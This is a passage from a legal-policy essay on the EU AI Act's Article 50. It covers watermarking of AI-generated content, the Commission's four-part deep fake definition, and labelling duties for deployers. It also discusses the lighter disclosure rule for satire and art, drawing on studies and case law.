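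The duty also excludes source code, including its comments. This exclusion is less secure than the others, because code consists of characters that people read, and the article says "text" without qualification. The Guidelines don't bind a court. There is a good technical argument for the exclusion, however, because a mandatory watermark would have made code slightly worse and done almost nothing to make it detectable. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, on two publicly downloadable models. On prose, the watermark changed the quality no more than a different random starting point would have. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points, and the detector still did little better than chance.

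Industrial and business-to-business systems can escape the duty only under three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The output is strictly technical, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions.
2. Only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it.
3. It is not intended for anyone outside, and safeguards such as access controls prevent foreseeable misuse.

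A car maker's generated drawings of a gearbox can therefore go unmarked on its internal system, but a generated picture of the finished car for a brochure must be marked because it is for the public.

Providers may omit the mark from content that users consume immediately and nobody stores, as in a video game or virtual reality, if marking is not technically feasible and people know the content is AI-generated. A notice at the start of the session can be enough. The exclusion would not cover a synthetic voice on a live phone call if the system also saves a recording.

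### How many generators mark their output

The best count of how many image generators mark their output predates the rules. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used generators. They took most from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from popular models and applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two images with each, normally one of a PhD student and one deep fake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then looked for marks in the metadata, ran the available detection tools, and read the companies' documentation and, where available, their code.

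The researchers found marks in the output of 19 generators, or 38%. The paper describes these generators as having adequate watermarking, which is generous. Five of them marked only some of their images, and several relied on metadata alone, which the researchers themselves doubt would be robust enough. Only Google's Gemini had both metadata and an invisible watermark, the combination that the Code now requires. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not detect watermarks that had no public detection tool, and saving the images may have removed some metadata.

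Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, against 11 of the 40 that built on someone else's. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models many of the smaller services used, put watermarks in some of their own models, but the marks often did not appear in images that other companies made with them. But Article 50(2) places the duty on the company that offers the finished system. Many of these companies are small, and only three of the 40 services outside Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that marking would work best in the models themselves, because a few developers supply most of the market.

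The study also found visible labels on the deep fakes from nine of the 50 generators. Five of these let users remove the label or put it only on images from the free version. The other four, or 8% of the total, labelled images automatically and gave users no way to opt out. This figure doesn't measure how well deployers disclose deep fakes, because Rijsbosch and colleagues treated the companies behind the generators as deployers as well as providers. Under the Guidelines, the deployer is normally the customer who decides to use the tool, such as an advertising agency, which could have added its own label to an image from any of the generators.

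The evidence from 2026 is mainly company announcements, so it can't show whether the overall share has risen. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, but that number includes deployers. The change is clear among the largest providers. The 2025 study found only C2PA marks in images from OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI now combines C2PA metadata with SynthID watermarks and offers a verification service for supported output. Google uses SynthID in its recent image models. These companies were already among the better performers in 2025, and we can infer little from their progress about the small apps that marked nothing.

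Text watermarking has spread more suddenly. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all the text it generates, with no way for users to turn this off. That includes code, which the Guidelines exempt. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot yet verify either company's claims about its watermark, because no public tool can test the deployed systems and neither company has released matching samples with and without the mark. The public cannot check a text for Claude's mark until Anthropic releases the public detector it has promised, though the Code would allow a signatory to let only verified experts use its detector.

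## What a deep fake is and how the EU deployer must disclose it

Providers must mark nearly everything their systems generate, but Article 50(4) requires deployers to label only deep fakes and some published texts. A cartoon dragon needs only a mark, whereas an agency's realistic video of a mayor resigning also needs a label. Deep fakes are fully exempt from labelling only when the law authorises their use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

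Under Article 3(60), a deep fake is an image, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. Text is never a deep fake, however misleading it is. The European Commission finds four conditions in the definition, and content must meet all of them:

1. **Resemblance:** the content is highly similar to its subject, though it need not be identical. The deployer has to compare the two objectively and consider how far the subject's distinctive features appear in the content.
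2. **Existing subject:** the subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. **Type of subject:** the subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. Persons include realistic avatars and voices, and objects include buildings, artworks and consumer goods. The Commission takes "entities" to mean animals and other living things, not companies, as a lawyer might expect. Events are realistic scenes or situations.
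4. **False appearance:** the content could mislead a person about whether it is authentic or truthful.

The first and third conditions rarely exclude anything realistic, so most disputes will concern the second and fourth.

### Invented people and the word "existing"

If a clinic advertises with a realistic AI-made video of a nurse who has never lived, the European Commission treats the video as a deep fake because she could plausibly exist. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover her, because she resembles no existing person. The Commission excludes only unrealistic subjects with no potential to mislead, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) also concludes from the draft Guidelines that content showing a natural-looking fictitious person is a deep fake even if no identifiable person's rights are at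 stake.

The best argument for this reading is the purpose of the law. If the invented nurse claims that a vaccine killed her patients, the video misleads viewers just as a fake of a real nurse would. Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, warns that a narrow reading could exempt some synthetic media from the transparency rules, and proposes interpreting "existing" in the light of the Act's goals. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, agrees that excluding wholly invented subjects would leave out much misleading content. She adds that the word "events" in the list of subjects suggests the definition covers pure fabrications. This second argument is weaker, because "events" also makes sense on the narrow reading, where it would cover generated footage of a flood that really happened.

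The main argument against the Commission's reading is that it makes "existing" almost redundant. A legislator who wanted to cover everything realistic could have written "realistic". *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes the 2021 proposal, which already contained "existing", and the negotiators kept the word while they changed much else in the article. The Commission's own first condition is also hard to apply under this reading, because it requires the deployer to compare the content with the subject it simulates, and the invented nurse has no original.

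Others worry about how much the wide reading covers. The think tank Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) points out that deployers will have to label any scene that could hypothetically be real. EASA (2026), which represents Europe's advertising self-regulators, argues that a catch-all rule would produce "labelling fatigue", with labels so common that people would learn no more from seeing one than from not seeing one.

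The Commission's result can be reached with less strain on the wording if "existing persons" refers to a kind of thing instead of particular individuals. Human beings exist, and a photorealistic nurse resembles them, whereas a dragon resembles no existing animal. This seems the most defensible basis for the wide reading, but a court could still reject it, especially since breaches carry heavy fines. Some lawyers have not adopted the wide reading. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, a commentary published on a legal news site, describes the rule as covering only content that resembles a real, identifiable subject. A clinic that relied on that description would risk a dispute with the authorities, who will probably start from the Guidelines.

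### What "authentic or truthful" means

Because "existing" excludes so little, the last condition usually decides the case, as Mondaq's *The New AI Labelling Rules For "Deployers" In The Advertising Supply Chain* observes. Authenticity concerns where content comes from and how it was made, such as whether a real person actually spoke. Truthfulness concerns whether what the content shows is factually correct. The definition joins the two with "or", so content can be a deep fake if it fails on either count. If the mayor really resigned by letter and an agency generates a video of him reading it aloud, the video is inauthentic even though the news is true.

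The test is objective. The European Commission does not require an intention to deceive, and Zolynski reads the wording the same way. This makes the rule easier to enforce, since an authority need not prove what a deployer intended, but it also means that a deployer can breach the rule in good faith.

Photorealistic content is more likely to be a deep fake, but context matters as much as realism, because an audience that expects an illusion is not misled by it. Cinema audiences know about special effects, so an AI-made prairie behind a real actor does not make a western a deep fake. Using AI to make an actor look thirty years younger probably does, although the lighter disclosure rule for artistic and similar works will usually apply.

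For chatbots, the Commission asks what an average person would notice, but for deep fakes it asks the deployer to consider the different groups in the audience it can reasonably foresee, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. Content that would falsely appear authentic to one of these groups may count as a deep fake, even if most viewers would recognise it as fake. The deployer need not consider people outside the foreseeable audience, so a company that puts a video in its staff newsletter need not consider how it would appear to schoolchildren if someone leaked it.

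This standard could be very demanding on the open internet, where children and elderly people are nearly always foreseeable viewers. A clip that is obviously a joke to a thirty-year-old may need a label because an elderly viewer would believe it. The Commission says only that such a group's mistaken belief "may suffice", and does not say how large the group must be.

### Small edits and retouched photographs

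Minor manipulation does not create a deep fake if it hardly affects what people believe about the content. The European Commission lists lighting changes, colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic adjustments and the removal of a passer-by as edits that could qualify. Whether an edit is minor depends on the context. An advertiser may replace a background for aesthetic reasons, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may mislead readers about what happened.

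*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a paper on where legitimate processing ends, gives the example of Google's Best Take, a camera feature that swaps faces in group photographs so that everyone smiles with open eyes. A wedding photographer who uses it could reasonably call the change cosmetic, since the guests were there and did smile at some point. A press photographer who used it on ministers leaving a failed summit would change what readers understand from the picture, and would probably have to label it. The provider must mark the image in both cases, because the Commission lists face replacement among the edits that need a mark. So a file can carry a mark even when the deployer need not label it.

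### The Commission's examples

The table gives the Commission's verdicts on some of its examples. The Commission's lists mostly don't give reasons, so those in the table are based on its account of the four conditions.

| Example | Deep fake? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar of a company's CEO congratulating the staff | Yes | Looks like a recording that nobody made |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | Yes | Listeners think the presenters are speaking |
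| Product that looks better than the real one | Yes | Misleads buyers about the product |
| Sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | Impossible scene |
| Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement | No | Impossible scene |
| Cartoon version of a picture of a historical event | No | Nobody takes it for a recording |
| Cloned voices for characters in an audiobook | No, if listeners know who is narrating | No deception about identity |
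| Real car in front of a generated background | No, if the car and its use are shown accurately | Background has little effect on what buyers believe |

The CEO's video is a deep fake even if she wrote every word and meant it. The disclosure duty does not depend on publication, so it covers a video made for employees. If staff already know that she uses an avatar, the video could fall outside the definition, but the company would have to show that new and less attentive employees know it too.

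A restaurant chain might use AI to make its burger look thicker and fresher than the one it sells. Article 50 would require the chain to label the picture because it misrepresents a real object. The article would not apply if a photographer produced the same misleading picture with glue, paint and good lighting, because no AI was involved.

The sphinx example shows why the deployer must assess the content as a whole. The Eiffel Tower exists and the picture may reproduce it perfectly, but nobody is likely to believe the scene. The Commission would presumably treat a picture of a real politician riding a dragon the same way. If the sphinx were replaced with a large drone, the picture could count as a deep fake, because the scene would be plausible and could cause alarm.

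The car advertisement is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Guidelines. The generated road could plausibly exist, and viewers may well believe that someone drove the car there, which looks like a false appearance under the Commission's definition of authenticity. The Commission nevertheless excludes the advertisement as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car's appearance, characteristics and use. It thus reads "existing" very widely and then uses the last condition to exclude many harmless cases, which answers part of EASA's complaint about excessive labels. The exclusion would not apply if the generated road were a steep, flooded track that the car could not manage, because the background would mislead buyers about what the car can do. An advertiser for a holiday resort also could not dismiss a generated beach as mere background, because the place is the product.

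### What counts as disclosure

Article 50(5) requires the deployer to inform people clearly and distinguishably by the time they are first exposed to the content. According to the European Commission, people must be able to notice and understand the label without technical tools or any special action, and to tell it apart from the information around it. A sentence in the terms of use or behind several menus does not meet this standard.

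The provider's mark does not meet the deployer's duty to disclose, because viewers need a detector to read it. An agency therefore cannot defend an unlabelled deep fake by pointing out that its video generator marked the file. The agency may rely on a very large online platform's labelling tool to inform viewers there if the tool produces a clear label, but the agency remains responsible for the disclosure.

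"First exposure" means the first time each viewer sees the content. Someone who joins a livestream after ten minutes won't see a label shown only in the first two seconds. If the deployer can foresee that people will miss the beginning, it must repeat the disclosure later where possible.

Deployers need not label deep fakes made before 2 August 2026, apparently even if they first publish them afterwards. The rule for text on matters of public interest is stricter, presumably because that duty depends on publication. A website that generates such an article in July 2026 and publishes it in September must label it.

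### The Code's measures and the EU icon

Article 50 does not specify what a label should look like, but the second part of the Code does for deployers who sign it. The European Commission requires signatories to use either its free EU icon or an equivalent label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". The letters must be the same height, and they must stay in English unless a national language law prevents it. Signatories may choose the size, colour and typeface, as long as people can read and recognise the label.

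The icon comes in three versions: "AI" with the word "generated", "AI" with the word "modified", and plain "AI". The Commission tested designs on users in several member states and found that the versions with explanatory words were significantly easier to notice and understand. For visual content, the Code encourages signatories to add this information but doesn't require it. They may use the plain icon, although viewers can't tell from it whether the whole scene is invented or someone has altered one face in a real photograph.

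The label must be recognisable at once, without a click or sustained attention, and must stay visible long enough for people to notice it. Beyond that, the requirements depend on the medium:

| Content | Form and position | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Icon or equivalent label where no other element covers it, for example at the top right | None, since it stays on the image |
| Video | Icon or equivalent label at the start; a spoken notice may only supplement it | After interruptions, and at regular intervals where possible; throughout is encouraged |
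| Audio | Short spoken disclaimer at the start, in the language of the content or English; also a visual label if a screen is available | After interruptions, and at regular intervals where appropriate |
| Text on matters of public interest | Icon or equivalent label above the text, near the headline or in a publication notice at the beginning | None |
| Deep fake for internal professional use only | Notice may instead appear in the interface or the room, before people see the content | None |

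These rules concern ordinary disclosure. Signatories have more freedom over placement in evidently artistic, satirical and similar works.

For audio, a signatory may replace the spoken disclaimer with a short recognisable sound, but only if it also teaches the public what the sound means. Accessibility laws may require further measures, such as a label that screen readers can detect or a vibration that warns deaf users before a recording plays. The Guidelines add no accessibility duties and leave deployers to check which existing laws apply to them.

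The video rules are partly meant to protect people who see only a screenshot or a short clip. But if the icon appears every thirty seconds, someone can share an unlabelled twenty-second clip taken between appearances. Only continuous display would prevent this, and the Code makes that optional. The Code also accepts an overlay that merely appears to be part of the video, so the label may be lost when a viewer downloads the file. Signatories must make their best effort to take the distribution chain into account, but the Code only encourages them to work with publishers and platforms to preserve the label.

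Besides adding labels, signatories must document how they disclose and make the staff involved aware of the duty, in proportion to their size. Those that regularly make deep fakes must have a process for checking that labels are present and correct. If someone reports a missing or wrong label and gives good reasons, the signatory must review the case and correct any breach without undue delay. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to provide a channel for such reports.

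Signing the Code does not prove that a deployer has complied with the law. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow its measures, and may treat this as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A deployer that doesn't sign can use another kind of label, but the European Commission suggests that it compare its method with the Code point by point. A small advertising agency will probably find it easier to use the icon.

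### Text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) has a parallel rule for AI-generated or manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets each part of this phrase:

- A text is **published** if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers can access it, even behind a paywall. A company's internal newsletter does not qualify.
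- It **informs** if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user informs him but is not published.
- **Matters of public interest** include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that merit public debate.

The rule covers a meteorological institute's automated storm warning and an AI-written summary of a newspaper article on a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel. The Commission excludes advertising copy only if it makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, although EASA argued that advertisements never fall under the rule.

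Deployers need not label such a text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication. The reviewer must examine the substance, including at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system review the text is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the article. The contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility must be easy to find.

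The Code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that identifies the responsible person and describes how the review is organised. They do not have to document each review, which saves work but leaves an authority with little evidence of whether anyone checked a particular article.

The exception for text checked by an editor doesn't cover deep fakes. A newspaper may publish an AI-written report on a council meeting without a label after its editor has checked it, but it must label an AI-made photograph of the meeting even if the same editor approved it. The likely reason is that an editor can verify the claims in a text, whoever wrote them, but checking a realistic generated picture doesn't stop readers from taking it as evidence that a camera recorded the scene. Editorial responsibility also lets people hold someone to account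 for errors in a text, but it doesn't help them recognise an artificial photograph.

The difference is awkward for a newspaper that also offers the same report as audio. If a synthetic voice reads the checked text and listeners take it for a human presenter, the recording is probably a deep fake and needs a spoken disclaimer, even though the written version needs no disclosure.

### Unlawful content with a correct label

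Labelling a deep fake does not make it lawful. A cosmetics company that makes a deep fake of an actress praising its cream may need her consent under the laws that protect people's images and voices. Data protection law also applies to deep fakes of identifiable living people, and copyright or trademark law may apply to the material in the video. Sexual deep fakes of people who have not consented remain illegal even if they are labelled.

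The label on the restaurant's burger advertisement likewise tells customers that the chain used AI, but not that the real burger is thinner. Interface points out more generally that a harmless picture and a seriously misleading one carry the same label. If the advertisement deceives customers about what they are buying, the chain may still breach consumer law. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, consumer law in most cases already banned misleading commercial practices of this kind before the AI Act.

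## The lighter rule for art, satire and fiction

Under Article 50(4), a deployer must still tell people about a deep fake that forms part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work, though in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The law firm Philip Lee describes this rule correctly but lists it under "categories of exception", next to the real exception for criminal investigations. A hurried reader could conclude that a film studio need not disclose a digitally revived actor.

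The rule gives the deployer more freedom over the form and place of the label. It also seems to require less information in the label, because the European Union limits the duty to disclosing "the existence of" the generated or manipulated content. A film can therefore probably carry a single notice that it contains AI-made images of an actor, without identifying the scenes. The provider's mark stays in the file whatever the genre. Chinese law has no equivalent rule for satire.

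### How an exemption became a lighter duty

The Commission's 2021 proposal did exempt some deep fakes from the duty to disclose. The exemption covered deep fakes that were necessary to exercise freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. It protected serious speech as well as jokes, but it was hard to apply. A satirist could argue that nearly any political deep fake was an exercise of free expression, and an authority could reply that the deep fake was unnecessary because he could have hired an impersonator.

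The Council's version of December 2022 was still an exemption, but it replaced the open test with a list of works that were "evidently" creative, satirical, artistic or fictional. Parliament's version of June 2023 kept the Commission's broad exemption and added a second rule, under which evidently creative, satirical or similar works needed only a disclosure that did not hamper their display. The two rules were inconsistent, since a satirist could have claimed the full exemption and ignored the second rule.

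The negotiators kept Parliament's lighter disclosure and dropped both exemptions. They also added "enjoyment" to "display", which helps satirists because a label can ruin a joke without covering any of the picture. Serious speech outside the arts lost the most protection. A campaign group that made a serious deep fake of an oil executive admitting to a spill could have argued under the 2021 text that the video needed no label, but the final text requires the ordinary label unless the video is evidently a work of art or something similar.

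### The kinds of work

The European Commission defines the five categories as follows:

- **Artistic** works are made for the purpose of art, including music, cinema and visual art.
- **Creative** works involve creative choices. Works with mainly functional or technical aims do not qualify.
- **Satirical** works are intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, such as irony, mockery or pastiche.
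- **Fictional** works are cultural works that put people, places or events in an imaginary but lifelike setting.
- **Analogous** works share core traits with the other four but don't fit neatly into any of them.

The deep fake may also be part of a programme, a single item comparable to television broadcasting in a media company's schedule or catalogue. Copyright protection is irrelevant, so a deployer need not show that a human author contributed enough to a generated video to qualify for it.

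The creative category could include almost any video, since somebody chose the camera angle and the music. The satirical category is narrower because it requires criticism, so a deep fake of the prime minister singing a pop song, made purely for fun, would have to count as creative. Copyright law is more generous to humorists. In *Deckmyn en Vrijheidsfonds v Vandersteen* (2014), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The owners of the original had argued that a parody must also have a critical purpose, but the court did not make this an essential characteristic. Voorhoof and Hoedt-Rasmussen (2014), in *Deckmyn v Vandersteen*, called the definition "very broad".

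The European Commission applies the lighter rule only to images, audio and video, so an AI-written satirical column about a minister may need an ordinary label unless an editor has checked it and takes responsibility for it.

### What "evidently" means

Since the categories are so wide, the word "evidently" does most of the work. The European Commission requires the nature of the work to be evident to the people exposed to it, and withholds the lighter rule from content that may seem unclear or ambiguous to them. It justifies this strict reading by the risk of deception that remains when a label is less prominent. Deployers should consider three factors:

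1. **Style:** whether the content has the typical features of its kind, such as irony or exaggeration in satire.
2. **Setting:** whether people associate the platform, medium or place with art, satire or fiction.
3. **Expectations:** what the audience expects, for example from a film or a video game.

"Evidently" refers to the kind of work, not to the use of AI. A song in a singer's cloned voice is evidently music even if every listener believes that she recorded it. Viewers of a film with a de-aged actor likewise know that the story is fiction, but they may need the disclosure to learn that software made the face.

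Satire fits this scheme less well, because viewers who recognise a minister's fake speech as satire usually also realise that he never gave it. If everyone realises this, the speech may not be a deep fake, in which case it needs no label. If many people believe the speech is real, it isn't evidently satirical and needs the ordinary label. The lighter rule is left to cover the cases in between, such as when a viewer recognises the satire but thinks the minister agreed to appear in the sketch, or when most of the audience recognises it and a few people don't.

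The Guidelines do not settle whether satire counts as evident when some viewers would recognise it and others would not. A video can count as a deep fake because one foreseeable group, such as elderly viewers, would believe it. If the satire also had to be evident to that group, the video would lose the lighter rule for the same reason that it needed a label. The European Commission seems to apply a milder standard in its example, because it accepts as satirical an AI-altered image of a politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise in a humorous manner" his policies, and does not require every viewer to understand it. The milder standard also makes more sense, because otherwise the lighter rule would almost never apply to satire, which the article names expressly.

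### Works that also inform or sell

When a deep fake both entertains and informs, the European Commission says its informative character "should always prevail", so the deployer must use the ordinary label. The Commission is less strict about commercial content, which it excludes from the lighter rule only if its nature is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such.

The word "always" goes further than the article, which doesn't mention informative content. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's definition of satire, since criticism of a politician normally tells people something about him. A satirist could cite *Deckmyn*, where the CJEU accepted that courts must interpret exceptions strictly but refused to add conditions that appeared neither in the wording nor in the ordinary meaning of "parody", because the exception had to remain effective. The analogy is imperfect because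 *Deckmyn* concerned copyright, where the opposing interest is an author's and not the public's. Still, a court could well read Article 50(4) the same way and give satire more room than the Guidelines do.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a weekly comedy show opens with a deep fake of a well-known newsreader announcing that the government has sold a mountain range to pay for a new airport. The news format makes the satire less obvious, but the absurd headline, the time slot and the audience's expectations make it evident, so the lighter rule should apply. The case is harder if the show also reports real events, as many satirical news shows do. The Commission applies its priority for information to "the deep fake", not to the whole programme, which suggests that the label depends on what the fake newsreader reads out. Invented headlines are satire, but if he reads out the findings of a real audit,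 viewers are getting their news from the fake, and it needs the ordinary label even though it is part of the same show.

The rule probably does most harm to **deadpan satire**. For example, a realistic fake press conference might show a transport minister announcing that no train will ever be late again, then explaining after forty seconds that the railway is abolishing timetables. The joke works because viewers believe the first half. Article 50(4) doesn't say when the satire must become evident, but disclosure is due by first exposure, so the natural reading is that people must be able to recognise the satire from the start. The video's content can't meet that test, so the satirist has to rely on where it appears. It probably qualifies for the lighter rule on a website known for satire, but probably not in a general social media feed, where people see it among real news clips and don't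 know who made it.

The European Commission lists films with de-aged actors or digital replicas of dead actors as artistic or fictional works, whether they are shown in cinemas or on streaming services. It also includes their trailers, even though these are advertisements. Using the same de-aged face in a perfume commercial would need a fresh assessment, because viewers do not necessarily expect fiction in a commercial.

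A documentary that reconstructs a secret wartime meeting with photorealistic AI footage will normally need the ordinary label, since viewers come to it for information and could mistake the scene for archive film. The European Commission allows that some documentaries are evidently creative or fictional, but the assessment depends on the film. A director can avoid the label by using a cartoon or visibly artificial animation, neither of which is a deep fake. The Commission says the lighter rule doesn't cover realistic AI-made Holocaust scenes on publicly available social media, presumably because people could take them for historical footage. A feature film with similar scenes would probably qualify, because cinema audiences know they are watching a drama.

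The lighter rule could apply to an **advertisement with a joke** if the advertisement is also a comic story, because it then isn't exclusively commercial. For example, a furniture shop might make a deep fake of a retired footballer who tries and fails to assemble a wardrobe. If he instead assembles it easily to show how simple it is, the shop is using the fake to make a claim about the product. The Commission excludes this kind of content, giving the examples of a teleshopping video and an artificial influencer who tests a sponsored product. Adding a joke at the end would not change much, because customers would still rely on the demonstration.

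The last case is a **satirical clip that someone reposts without its context**. The satirist publishes it on her comedy channel with a label beside the video, and a stranger copies only the video into a neighbourhood group. The stranger is not a deployer, and the satirist is responsible only for the audience she could reasonably foresee. This limit helps her if she published behind a paywall, but much less on an open platform where she knows people share her clips. Her best protection is to make the satire recognisable within the clip. If she cuts a shorter version for another platform, she should assess it again, because the satire may no longer be evident there.

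In 2024, the American humorist Christopher Kohls published a fake campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a lawsuit over a Californian law on election deep fakes, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that ordinary people had mistaken satirical videos by Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs for authentic ones (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025).

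### How to disclose without spoiling the work

The Guidelines leave the form of disclosure to the deployer, who may consider the work, its audience and its context. The Code is more specific. Its first draft offered "non-intrusive" placement, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, and in the final text the European Commission names possible places:

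| Where people encounter the work | Where a signatory may put the label |
|---|---|
| Website, app or other digital interface | Beside the picture or audio player, in the interface, in a short note, or as an unobtrusive icon with more detail on a click |
| Cinema, festival, gallery or exhibition | At the entrance or point of sale, on the ticket, or in a leaflet or introduction |
| Disc or other physical carrier | On the packaging |
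| Generally | In accompanying notes or a description, or in the opening or end credits |

Signatories are also exempt from the general rules on placement, so they need not embed the icon in the picture or repeat it during a video. But the label's design rules still apply, including the requirement to show the letters "AI". If a satirist writes a humorous caption under a video saying that the minister in it is fake, the caption does not meet the Code's requirements unless those letters also appear.

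End credits are an odd item in the list because the Code also requires disclosure by the time of first exposure, and viewers see the end credits only after the film. The European Commission says in the Guidelines that the timing should take account of the "specificities" of artistic works, which may leave room for later disclosure. A studio that relied on end credits alone would still take a risk for little benefit, since it could add a line to the opening credits or the streaming description.

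The lighter rule helps radio least. Under the same design rules, a sketch that uses a cloned voice would normally begin with the spoken disclaimer, so listeners would know from the start that the voice is fake. A station that hasn't signed the Code could try making an announcement at the start of the programme and repeating it for people who tune in late.

Before the final Guidelines came out, Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there was no detailed guidance on what the flexible regime should look like. The final Guidelines have done little to change this. Cinemas and streaming services now have a usable set of options, but a satirist on social media still has to guess how small a label may be.

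### The rights of the people depicted

The lighter rule relaxes only the duty to disclose. The European Commission says a deployer cannot use it to justify infringing other people's rights under data protection or intellectual property law. The 2021 proposal had this safeguard in the article. In the final Act it is only in a recital, which cannot create a duty by itself, but those laws apply anyway.

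Those laws contain their own protections for humour, so a satirist does not always need permission. EU copyright law permits exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires member states to reconcile data protection with artistic expression. In *Deckmyn*, a Flemish nationalist politician had handed out calendars with a drawing based on the cover of a 1961 comic book, in which a man in a white tunic throws coins to a crowd. The new drawing replaced the man with the mayor of Ghent and showed people wearing veils and people of colour picking up the coins. The CJEU held that even a genuine parody must strike a fair balance between free expression and the rights of the copyright holders. If the drawing did convey a discriminatory message, the copyright holders had in principle a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated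 with it. The CJEU left the decision to the Belgian court. A deployer who turns a film character into a satirical deep fake should expect the same kind of weighing, whether or not the deep fake is labelled.

### Do compulsory labels damage satire?

The case against labelling satire rests on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, and Article 13 says that the arts "shall be free of constraint". The argument runs roughly like this:

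1. Some satire works only if people briefly take the imitation for the real thing.
2. A label that people see when they start watching prevents this.
3. A duty to add the label therefore restricts the work itself.
4. Such a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and courts should examine restrictions on satire with particular care.
5. Other laws and public rebuttal can deal with harmful fakes at less cost to free expression.
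6. The EU should therefore not require labels on satire.

The first premise is true only of some satire, such as deadpan work like the railway press conference. Most political comedy exaggerates from the start, so its audience loses little by learning that a computer made the picture.

Defenders of Article 50(4) can use the lighter rule to answer the premise that labels interfere with satire, since a note in a programme description hardly affects a sketch. But the rule allows more discreet labels for more obvious satire, even though an obvious joke would survive a large label. Deadpan satire, which a label hurts most, gets the ordinary label. Defenders can reply that deadpan satire also misleads the most people. The law cannot let viewers believe the fake at first and also protect those who stop watching before they realise it is satire.

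The third premise seems right, at least for deadpan satire. One could object that a label only adds a true fact, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected a similar defence in *Kohls*. California allowed satirical election deep fakes only with a notice that they had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody, and the court held that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The EU label is less intrusive because it reads "AI" and does not explain that the content is a joke. But on a realistic fake press conference, it still reveals most of what the satirist wanted viewers to find out for themselves.

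The fourth premise has good support in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which sets the minimum protection EU courts must give to Charter rights that correspond to rights in the European Convention. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the court found that Austria had violated free expression by banning a painting that showed public figures with naked painted bodies and heads taken from newspaper photographs. It said that satire naturally provokes through exaggeration and distortion, so any interference requires particular care. *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria* (2007) bears more directly on the meaning of "evidently". A magazine had invented a quotation in which a ski racer hoped his injured rival would break his other leg too. The Austrian courts convicted the journalist of defamation because a hurried reader might take the quotation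 seriously. The Strasbourg court was not convinced that the average reader would miss the satire.

*Nikowitz* is an argument against letting a few credulous viewers decide whether satire is evident under Article 50(4). But neither case shows that labels are unlawful. Austria had banned a painting and punished a writer, whereas Article 50 lets satirists publish whatever they like if they add a short factual notice. A printed article also gives more clues that it is satire than a perfect copy of a minister's face and voice does. A fine for a missing label would be harder to defend than the labelling duty itself, particularly a large fine on a small comedy group.

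The fifth premise is the weakest in Europe. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California said that defamation, privacy and copyright law, along with fact-checking and counter-speech, were less restrictive ways to protect elections. This was decisive under American constitutional law, because the state had to use the least restrictive means and had not shown that the alternatives would fail. EU courts also consider milder measures, but these must achieve the aim about as well. Many false videos defame nobody, and when one does, a judgment usually comes long after people have seen it. A correction may never reach them.

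Other reasons for the Californian ruling do not carry over to Europe. The state's law covered election content that might harm candidates but not content that might help them, and it let almost anyone who received a video sue. The disclaimer had to be so large that it would often fill the screen. The state proposed dropping the size requirement, but the court replied that the remaining rule would single out satire while leaving more harmful deceptions unlabeled. The EU, by contrast, requires labels on deep fakes generally and applies a lighter rule to satire. The Californian order protects only the plaintiffs named in it from enforcement.

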